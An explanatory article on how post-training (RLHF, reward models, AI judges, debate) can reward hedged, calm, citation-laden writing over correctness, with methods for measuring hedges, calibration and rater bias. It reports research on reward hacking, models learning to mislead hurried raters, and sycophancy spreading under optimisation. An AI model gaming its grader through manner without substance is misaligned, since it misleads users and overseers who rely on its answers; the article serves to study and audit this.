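# How AI Systems Learn to Sound Reasonable to Their Graders, and How to Test and Correct It

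## How training on judgements can reward a manner of writing

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text and then train them further on judgements of their answers. In this later stage, called post-training, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that predicts people's choices, or another language model following written instructions. Training tends to strengthen whatever the grader rewards, including how an answer sounds, and an answer can sound careful, fair and well informed without being right.

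In an invented example, someone writes, "A test for a disease picks up 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. One person in a hundred has the disease. I tested positive. How likely am I to have it?"

One answer reads: "About 9%. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 test positive too. Nine out of 98 is roughly 9%."

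Another reads: "No single result can settle the matter, and some clinicians would rightly warn against reading too much into one. That said, the literature on diagnostic accuracy generally regards 90% sensitivity as strong evidence. Allowing for the occasional false positive, a figure of around 80 to 90% seems a fair estimate."

The short answer is right, and the long one is out by a factor of about nine. Any grader who does the sum will choose correctly. But a grader with forty more pairs to get through may skip the sum and judge by the prose alone, and the wrong answer sounds more carefully considered. It may still lose, since reward models often score hedged answers lower on factual questions. But if it wins even slightly more often than it should, training can turn that way of writing into a habit.

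### From judgements to a trained model

The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a human rater which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the answers raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Then the model in training, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model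 is accurate.

In that last phase, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and it has learned only from which answer won each comparison. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that its single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all at once. Some interfaces record how strongly a rater preferred one answer (an early one at Anthropic had eight steps), but most developers reduce the record to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The record is then the same whether a rater picked an answer for its arithmetic or for its composure. Rafailov and colleagues propose a method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It optimises the same objective, so it does not protect against a bias in the comparisons.

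An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model receives a prompt, some written principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Its picks then train a reward model, just as human raters' picks would. Much of the appeal is cost. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, puts a human preference at one to ten dollars or more and an AI preference at under a cent. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from early arguments over the method, that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. That bias is a concern for the manner of writing because noise mostly averages out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent preference for, say, answers with citations stays in the reward, where training can exploit it. AI companies still pay for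 human preference data, and Lambert reports that they treat it as a competitive advantage.

More recently, developers have had AI judges score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard way to train on tasks that have no checkable answer. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a question about a museum exhibit, in which one criterion requires exactly five artifacts and another requires the response to communicate clearly. The judge can check the first by counting. The clarity criterion openly rewards manner, perhaps rightly, but the judge has to decide what clear writing looks like.

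Debate lets the grader see an opponent's objections to an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then declares a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali looks better until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge does not have to think of the passport, because the opponent has a reason to bring it up. In the same way, an opponent could ask which literature on diagnostic accuracy supports a figure of 80 to 90%.

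The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The judge, either a person or a model trained to predict a person's verdict, may also still favour the calmer debater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists among the premises of a safety argument that a system which performs well in the debate game is mostly honest. That premise is less plausible if debaters can win by sounding calm.

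### Four cues and what they normally tell a reader

The sober manner is a way of writing that consists of four countable features, or cues: hedges, an even tone, concessions to the other side, and citations or claims of expertise. An answer's substance is its correctness, sound reasoning and usefulness, and an answer can have either the manner or the substance without the other.

It is reasonable for readers to trust these cues in one another. A person who says "probably" gives up some of the credit for being certain, and people who know a subject well tend to know where it gets doubtful. But a hedge is informative only if it is backed, meaning that it appears where the writer is less likely to be right. The match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right is called calibration. A grader can't judge calibration from a single answer, and so can't tell whether one "it seems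 likely" is backed.

An even tone is weaker evidence, but it still counts for something, because people with a grievance or something to sell often find it hard to stay calm. A language model has no temper to control, so it can keep an even tone without effort.

To concede an opponent's best point, a writer has to understand it and give the reader a reason to disagree with the writer's conclusion. A writer can avoid both with a vague concession such as "Critics have raised legitimate concerns," which names no critic and no concern and doesn't change that conclusion.

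Citations make a claim more credible because a reader can look them up and catch a false one, just as a doctor's signed statement is more credible because the doctor could lose their licence for lying. This works only if somebody checks, and a rater with three minutes per answer usually won't. A phrase like "the literature on diagnostic accuracy" is even safer for the writer because it names no source to look up.

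Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how easily a small model, with four billion parameters, could produce various surface features on request. It produced specific words every time, phrases of blessing 99% of the time, praise of its own answer 95% of the time and a rigid output format 66% of the time. None of these features is a sober cue, but a hedge or a "critics argue" is surely closer in difficulty to a stock phrase than to a strict format, and so easier to produce than a correct answer to the disease question.

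Style still has value. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* argues that it is bound up with the information itself and that readers benefit from it. A justified hedge is part of an answer's substance, so training that removed every hedge would make answers worse.

### True quality, approval and the training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused under the word "reward". True quality is what the developers want, for example whether a program works, and establishing it in practice takes experts with no time limit. The rater's approval is one person's judgement after a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that approval, such as a reward model's score, used because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

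A cue can enter between true quality and raters' approval, or between that approval and the reward model's score. In the first case, raters may approve of citations they have not opened, and even a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will then reward those citations. In the second, raters may choose well and for good reasons, but the reward model may reward a feature that was only correlated with their choices. If the better answers in the data happened to contain more concessions, for example, scoring concessions highly would predict the raters' choices well. More careful raters would fix the first problem but do little about the second. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed, concerns the first.

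It is hard to know in advance which way a grader will err. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that hurried people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and assertive writing is nearly the opposite of hedged writing. Yet Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists hedging among the recurring marks of early chat models that had been trained too hard against their reward. Both can be true for different graders and questions, so a general finding about "tone" is of little use to an auditor.

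Reward hacking is when a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's errors without doing the task better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one reward model in place of human graders and training other reward models on its labels. As Lambert summarises the result, the trained reward model's score kept rising while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar pattern for AI judges on medical and science questions, where the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score rose together at first and then diverged. In both cases, a developer who tracked only the training score would miss the problem.

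Wang and colleagues deliberately made the reward diverge from true quality. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and they introduced a bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. In six of eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn to do so. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

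They also asked why some biases took hold sooner than others. Early in training, they measured whether each feature appeared more often in successful answers or in failed ones. On an instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successes, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise, which was much more common in failures, was not exploited until around step 478. There were only six runs, but it is plausible that rewarding good work also reinforces the features that tend to appear in it. Sober cues tend to appear in good work in much of the human writing from which models learn. If the pattern carries over, training would exploit a grader's bias towards these cues relatively early.

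### How far a small preference can go

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a large difference pushes the chance towards 0 or 100%.

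The numbers from here on are invented. Suppose adding a cue to an answer raises its reward by 0.4 and changes nothing else. Between two equally good answers, the one with the cue wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. An answer that is better by 0.3 on its merits but lacks the cue wins only 47.5% of the time against one that has it. An auditor can use the same formula to estimate how much a cue adds to the reward, by collecting matched pairs (answers with the same content that differ in one cue) and counting how often the grader prefers the version with the cue. Sixty wins in a hundred correspond to an increase of about 0.4.

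A 60–40 lean sounds mild. What training makes of it depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, whose strength developers usually write as β. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that best trades reward against drift:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the more the reward, rather than the starting policy, determines these probabilities.

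Let β be 0.1, and let the cue appear in 10% of the starting model's answers. Every answer with the cue gains a factor of exp(0.4 / 0.1) = exp(4), about 54.6, over an equally good answer without it. The starting odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplied by 54.6 they become 6.07, and odds of 6.07 to 1 are a share of about 86%. So a grader that leans 60–40 yields a policy that uses the cue in six answers out of seven, with no gain in substance at all. The same calculation for other values, always starting from 10%:

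| Worth of the cue | Win rate in matched pairs | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 14% | 86% | 99.7% |

The upper row should worry an auditor more, because a win rate of 52.5% is hard to distinguish from chance, yet at β = 0.1 it more than doubles the cue's frequency. Detecting it reliably takes roughly three thousand matched pairs, so a test on two hundred pairs that finds "no significant bias" does not show that training will leave the cue's frequency unchanged.

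The calculation assumes that answers with and without the cue otherwise earn the same rewards, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real runs only approximate. The value of β can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, so these percentages can't be applied to an actual system.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here, the trait spreads exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have the trait than among those that lack it. A trait that the starting model never shows cannot spread this way. The grader's usual preference does not always determine whether a trait spreads, because when β is small, a few extremely high-scoring answers can dominate the average.

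Their experiments concern sycophancy, here agreement with a user's mistaken belief, so they provide no direct evidence about hedges or citations, but they do support the mechanism. For each question, the researchers used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a simpler kind of optimisation than reinforcement learning. Agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and less common on the others.

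Some current training recipes have no drift penalty, so the formula above does not hold for them. Lambert's *Lecture 10* names two Chinese models of 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as examples. It notes that reinforcement learning still tends to stay fairly close to the starting model because the policy learns from its own samples, but no explicit term sets the stopping point. The question also remains relevant for reasoning models trained on checkable rewards, such as passing a software test. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* observes that these models still go through a great deal of RLHF.

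### Three claims that need separate tests

People who complain that models learn to sound reasonable may mean any of three things. The first is that graders prefer a sober manner when the content is the same. The second is that training produces the manner without the substance. The third is that the model infers what its grader wants and writes to match.

Matched pairs can show that a grader favours a cue, but they don't show what effect training will have. Other parts of the reward may outweigh that preference. Training may also improve substance along with the cue. For example, a policy rewarded for citations might learn to look things up if the grader opens the cited sources.

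To show that training makes a model sound more reasonable without making it more accurate, researchers have to give the model the same questions before and after training, count the cues of reasonableness in its answers, and check whether the answers are correct. Even then, the grader's preferences may not be the cause. The example answers used in fine-tuning may have come from cautious writers, and a model that learned to copy them would hedge regardless of what any grader preferred.

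The strongest claim is that a model aims at its grader, and neither of those tests covers it. The exp(reward/β) calculation doesn't require the policy to represent a grader. Answers with the cue become more probable, much as a breeder can select for a coat colour that the animals know nothing about. When a model learns that its next grader penalises hedges, it should stop hedging if it aims at its grader, and continue if hedging is only a habit.

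## Counting the cues and checking whether hedges are backed

To find out whether training changes how a model writes, an auditor needs to measure each cue. Hedges are the easiest to count because many are single words. The simplest tool is two word lists, one of hedges and one of boosters (words that express confidence).

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, publish such a pair in full. They had four models judge who was at fault in almost 3,000 personal disputes from Reddit, and wanted to know how tentatively the models explained their verdicts. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any form of "seem" or "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score is

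net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words

so hedged text scores below zero. They leave out explanations of fewer than 20 words, where a single "may" would swing the result.

The wrong answer to the disease question in the previous section has 50 words and one listed hedge, "seems", so it scores −2. The right answer scores 0, so the two are ranked correctly, but the count leaves out most of the wording that makes the wrong answer sound careful, such as "some clinicians would rightly warn" and "generally". A short list like this one gives few false alarms but many misses.

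### What word lists get wrong

Negation is the best-known problem. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a listed word if "not", "never" or a similar word appears within the three words before it. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, counted words without such a rule in 85 interviews with four public figures. The list treated both "never" and "absolutely" as marks of certainty, so the phrase "never absolutely totally confident" scored as highly certain. For the investor Ray Dalio, the month-to-month correlation between gloomy and emphatic language was 0.851 using word counts, but 0.206 when a language model classified whole sentences.

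Chen attributes the difference to the word lists, but the scoring formula probably contributed. As printed, it multiplies each month's rate by the number of interviews in that month. A month with many interviews then scores high on every category, so any two categories will tend to rise together. Dividing by the number of words avoids this.

The same word can also be a hedge in one context but not in another. "I think" is often a hedge, but *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) points out that it may not be one in reply to "what do you think?" Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but found no hedges in the 200 uses they read. About two thirds asserted that somebody's behaviour was reasonable, and the rest judged a feeling or reaction in the same way.

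Borrowed lists need the same check. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier collections into 536 "hedging terms" for medical notes. Three reviewers judged that 386 of these terms signal more doubt, 46 (including "definitely") signal more certainty, and 104 signal neither. An auditor who counted all 536 as hedges would be wrong about more than a quarter of the list. Reading a couple of hundred matches for the listed terms in the model's own answers takes an afternoon and would expose most such errors.

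If a model quotes a user's "maybe", the hedge count goes up even though the model expressed no doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because their models seldom quoted, but the problem matters for tasks such as summarising documents, where models quote often.

Polite hedges are harder to filter out. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why people hedge. They do it when they are in doubt, but also to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who says "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be quite sure that you did. Measures of conversational receptiveness, a courteous way of disagreeing, count such hedges on purpose, but counting them in a measure of doubt is an error.

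Word lists are less useful for the other cues. van Nuenen and Sachdeva list harsh words, such as "selfish" and "toxic", whose absence is a rough sign of an even tone. "According to" marks some appeals to a source, but a reader has to identify concessions. The same researchers had two people read 100 reasoning traces, the text some models write while working towards an answer, and judge whether the model had seriously tested its own conclusion or only wavered. The two agreed in about nine cases out of ten. A language model then applied the same test to nearly 10,000 traces. Of the three models, QwQ-32B hedged the most, but it seriously tested its conclusion in only 14% of traces, against 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ranking the models by hedge count would therefore have put QwQ-32B first for carefulness, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

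### Genuine and performed hesitancy

Wikipedia's editors have long objected to "weasel words", phrases like "It has been claimed that" which sound specific but don't name who made the claim. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) describes how researchers trained early hedge detectors on articles with these phrases marked.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for text written by language models. It compares 225 argumentative texts, 75 from each of three groups. Experts wrote the first group for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote the second for sites such as Medium, all before November 2022. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the third, on questions drawn from the experts' topics.

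Bakhshi calls a marker of doubt genuine if it gives a claim a degree of confidence or ties the claim to evidence. Examples include "may", "probably", "judging by the biopsy results" and "we measured". Performed hesitancy sounds like doubt but does neither. It includes stock phrases about complexity, such as calling a relationship "deeply nuanced", and vague references to other perspectives, such as "It depends on how one defines causation." Bakhshi also counts ten rhetorical devices, including rhetorical questions and the tricolon, a run of three parallel phrases.

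Dividing each count by the number of sentences gives three densities: ρ for rhetorical devices, ε_g for genuine markers and ε_p for performed ones. Bakhshi builds two metrics from them, form-meaning divergence (FMD) and the genuine-to-performed ratio (GPR):

FMD = ρ × ε_p / (ε_g + 1)

GPR = ε_g / (ε_p + 1)

FMD is meant to be high when a text is rhetorically elaborate and its doubts are mostly for show. The third metric, rhetorical device distribution entropy (RDDE), measures how evenly the devices are spread. It divides a text into K windows of up to 50 words and takes p_k as the share of the devices that fall in window k:

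RDDE = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k / log₂ K

A perfectly even spread gives 1, and putting every device in one window gives 0. Bakhshi expects expert writers to save their devices for the difficult points of an argument and therefore score lower.

| Average per text | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
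| FMD | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| GPR | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| RDDE | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.753 |

The models' texts contain performed hesitancy at twice the human rate, with about twelve such phrases in a typical model text and five in a typical expert one. The models ended 24% of their texts by leaving the question open, compared with under 3% for the experts.

The plain densities are more useful here than FMD and GPR. Genuine markers are more common than performed ones in all three groups, yet all three have a GPR below 1, which Bakhshi reads as a sign that performed markers outweigh genuine ones. This happens because Bakhshi added 1 to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and that 1 is much larger than the densities. Dividing the group averages directly gives roughly five genuine markers per performed one for experts, three for non-experts and two for models. The models rank last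 on this measure but in the middle on GPR.

There are also reasons to be careful with the doubling itself. Bakhshi told the models to take a position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, but the human authors received no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the instruction to engage with uncertainty probably suppressed performed hesitancy, so the real gap is wider. It might just as well have caused some of it, since a model told to show uncertainty may write "it depends" even when it has no particular doubt to report. Only a second set of texts, written without the instruction, could settle this. Bakhshi also used a language model to annotate the texts, which the method allows, but did not systematically test its labels against those of human coders.

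A more basic limit is that Bakhshi's count defines "performed" by wording, regardless of what the writer knew. In the wrong answer about the disease test, "seems" would count as genuine, and so would "the literature on diagnostic accuracy generally regards", because it attributes the claim to a source, though an unnamed one. Yet "it depends on how one defines causation" is sometimes the right thing to say. The count is a reasonable way to find stock phrases, but it can't show whether a hedge is backed.

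### Are the hedges on the right answers?

To check whether hedges are backed, an auditor has to mark the answers. Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Each hedges 30 answers and gets 80 right overall, so neither a word list nor an accuracy score distinguishes them. But A gets 12 of its hedged answers right, while B gets 24 right.

| | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged |
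|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 30 (40%) | 68 of 70 (97%) |
| Model B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |

Someone who double-checks all of A's hedged answers will catch 18 of its 20 mistakes. Doing the same for B will catch 6 of 20, the average result of checking 30 answers at random. Only A's hedges inform the reader, although both models could have used exactly the same words.

Ulmer and colleagues put this kind of result into one number, Yule's Y. They compare words that strengthen a claim with words that weaken it, but the formula works equally well for unhedged and hedged answers:

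Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers without a hedge, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers with one. For A, ad is 68 × 18 = 1,224 and bc is 2 × 12 = 24, so Y is 0.75. For B, both products are 336, so Y is 0. A negative Y means the model hedges more often when it is right. The four counts should always be reported with the score, because Y is 1 whenever either b or c is zero. A model that hedged once in a hundred answers, and was wrong that time, would get a perfect score.

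Real models fall somewhere between A and B. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) studied unprompted hedges and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so Y was about 0.24. The hedges therefore carried some information, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Some questions left out what they referred to, so the model had to guess. Wrong answers to these were hedged 27.3% of the time, hardly more than the 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions.

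The choice of hedge was more informative in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which took claims a Qwen model made from its own knowledge and grouped them by wording. The model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order. But Qwen used no such phrase in two thirds of its answers, and was right on 58.7% of those. Its plain statements were much less reliable than those it said it was confident or certain about, and an auditor who counted both as "confident" would miss that difference.

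### Hedges and the model's own confidence

When a model hedges in the wrong places, it may be unable to detect when it is likely to be wrong, or it may have some indication of this that doesn't affect its wording. Training it to hedge in line with its confidence could help in the second case but not much in the first. To tell which case applies, researchers need an estimate of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on its hedges.

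*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measures a model's confidence by asking each question another 20 times. If 4 of the 20 new answers contradict a sentence in the first answer and the rest support it, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. (An answer that neither contradicts nor supports the sentence counts as half a contradiction.) A hedge's "marker internal confidence" is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. This measure lets a model use hedges in its own way, so "perhaps" could go with 90% confidence as long as it did so reliably.

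They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too. Within a dataset, a marker predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The markers' confidence levels were also close together. The table below gives their spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so if the mean is 0.75, a spread of 0.20 is a standard deviation of 0.15. "Ranking agreement" is how well the order of the markers on one dataset matches their order on another, where 1 is a perfect match.

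| Model | Spread between markers | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Some bunching is expected, since a model will usually repeat an answer it chose in the first place, but the last column is harder to explain this way. For four of these five models, much of the apparent agreement came from whether the model hedged at all, and the order of the hedges themselves was unstable. An auditor of models like these would lose little by recording only whether an answer has a hedge.

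Liu and Cohan also tried telling four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. The spread between markers shrank in all four, for Llama from 0.29 to 0.13. They had instructed every model to hedge, kept the answers short and turned reasoning off or down to the minimum, so their results may not hold for long answers or for hedges that a model volunteers. Repeated sampling also measures consistency rather than correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer 21 times, leaving out the hedge would match its confidence but mislead the reader. An audit therefore needs to compare hedges with both the model's consistency and its accuracy.

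Choosing the words is itself a source of error. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, samples from known probability distributions and asked them to choose a description from a seven-step scale running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly gave the same description for the same input, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them exact summary figures instead of samples didn't solve the problem. The scoring for uncertainty may have been a little harsh. Even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, and models were penalised for leaving some descriptions unused, so a model that called every prediction "highly certain" would have lost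 marks for a defensible choice.

Hedges can also come from the conventions of the training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, with no later training on anyone's judgements. Invented historical events were much less predictable to the model than real ones, so it had some internal sign of what was unfamiliar. Yet it used expressions of ignorance in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. In the texts it learned from, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. The researchers call their result suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. If it holds, a model can learn to hedge in the wrong places by imitation alone.

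Hedging also depends on whom a model is supposed to be talking to. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the social setting. In one version the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in others a suspect under interrogation or a citizen before a monarch. Without a role, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in percentages. Before a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Yule's Y ranged from 1 to below zero across models and settings. Small counts may explain some of the extremes, since Y reaches 1 easily, but they can't explain the changes in how often the models hedged.

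People also vary in what they mean by a hedge. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found that "possible" can stand for probabilities from 17% to 89%. But each person tends to be fairly consistent, so a listener can learn what a particular speaker means by it. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should be consistent in the same way. Until they are, an auditor should test hedges under the system prompt that users will get, and keep that prompt fixed when comparing two versions of a model.

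## Testing what wins over human raters

A model can hedge constantly even if its raters neither like nor dislike hedging. An auditor can find out what raters reward by showing them pairs of answers that differ only in one trait, such as hedging, and recording which answer they choose.

For the disease question, one pair could compare "About 9%" with "It's probably about 9%", with the same arithmetic after each. Another could give the wrong answer, 80 to 90%, with and without the phrase "the literature on diagnostic accuracy". The study needs both right and wrong answers because raters who like a hedge equally on both are rewarding the wording. Wrong answers also let the auditor measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

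Matched pairs can't show how often a cue makes a wrong answer beat a right one. To measure that, the auditor has raters compare a plain right answer with a wrong one, with and without the cue on the wrong answer. If the wrong answer wins 20% of the time without a citation and 30% with one, the citation makes raters choose the wrong answer in one more comparison out of every ten.

Changing a single cue takes some care because adding a hedge also makes an answer longer, and length can sway a hurried rater. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the average lengths of their hedged and unhedged messages within two words of each other. Raters who see two nearly identical answers may also guess what the study is about, so it helps to mix the matched pairs with ordinary comparisons. Alternatively, each rater can see only one version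 and say whether they approve of it, which is closer to how people normally read answers but requires more raters.

Half of the raters, chosen at random, should have what they need to check answers: a calculator, working links, a search engine and enough time. The choice has to be random because people who choose to check are probably already more suspicious. If answers with a citation win 60% of comparisons among raters who can't check and 50% among those who can, raters were using the citation as a substitute for checking, and better tools would solve the problem. If those answers win 60% in both groups, raters simply like citations and the tools won't help.

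People often don't check AI answers even when they can. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, links and a search panel. Half of the AI answers were wrong, and participants given no added information about uncertainty accepted about half of the wrong ones. The researchers logged clicks and searches, which any study of this kind should do. They recruited 275 people but had to exclude 83 who failed screening or attention checks, so an auditor should recruit more raters than the calculation below requires.

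### How many comparisons a study needs

If raters don't care about a cue, each version should win half the time. The number of comparisons needed to tell a true win rate p from 50% is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study will detect a real preference of this size four times out of five. For p = 0.6, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the denominator is 0.01, so n is 194.

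That figure assumes independent comparisons, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between them is ρ, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.2 in planning their study. With ten comparisons per rater, that gives a factor of 2.8.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons | Total with ten per rater, ρ = 0.2 |
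|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 132 |
| 60% | 194 | 543 |
| 55% | 783 | 2,192 |
| 52.5% | 3,138 | 8,786 |

The pairs should also cover many questions. If 194 people all judge one pair, the result is precise but applies only to that pair.

Each row gives the number of comparisons needed to test one cue under one condition. Testing four cues on right and wrong answers, with and without the means to check them, makes 16 combinations. Detecting a 60% preference in every combination takes 3,104 independent comparisons in total. Showing that a preference differs between two groups takes more comparisons than a single test. To tell a 60% win rate among raters who can't check from 50% among those who can, the auditor needs about 390 in each group. Most auditors won't be able to run every test, so it makes sense to start with the cue that has become more common during training.

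### Hedges and confident wording

Earlier work suggested that raters reward confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* that hedges made people less willing to accept an answer. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the first-person hedge in that title had more effect than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

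*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) separated the wording of an AI answer almost completely from its content. Participants read a hard geography question and the first few words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English.

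Participants relied on confidently worded AI answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They relied even more often on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is", which express neither doubt nor extra certainty. An auditor should therefore test plain, hedged and confident versions of an answer. Without the plain version, the auditor could wrongly conclude that adding "definitely" increases reliance.

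The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so they may read less into a hedge. If that is the reason, hedges could also lose their effect on people who use a model that hedges all the time, though Rathi and colleagues didn't test this. Their participants could also judge only the opening words of an answer. Raters who can read the whole answer may pay less attention to the opening.

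In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario. The researchers had inserted an error into most of the explanations and changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious"). They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

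| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
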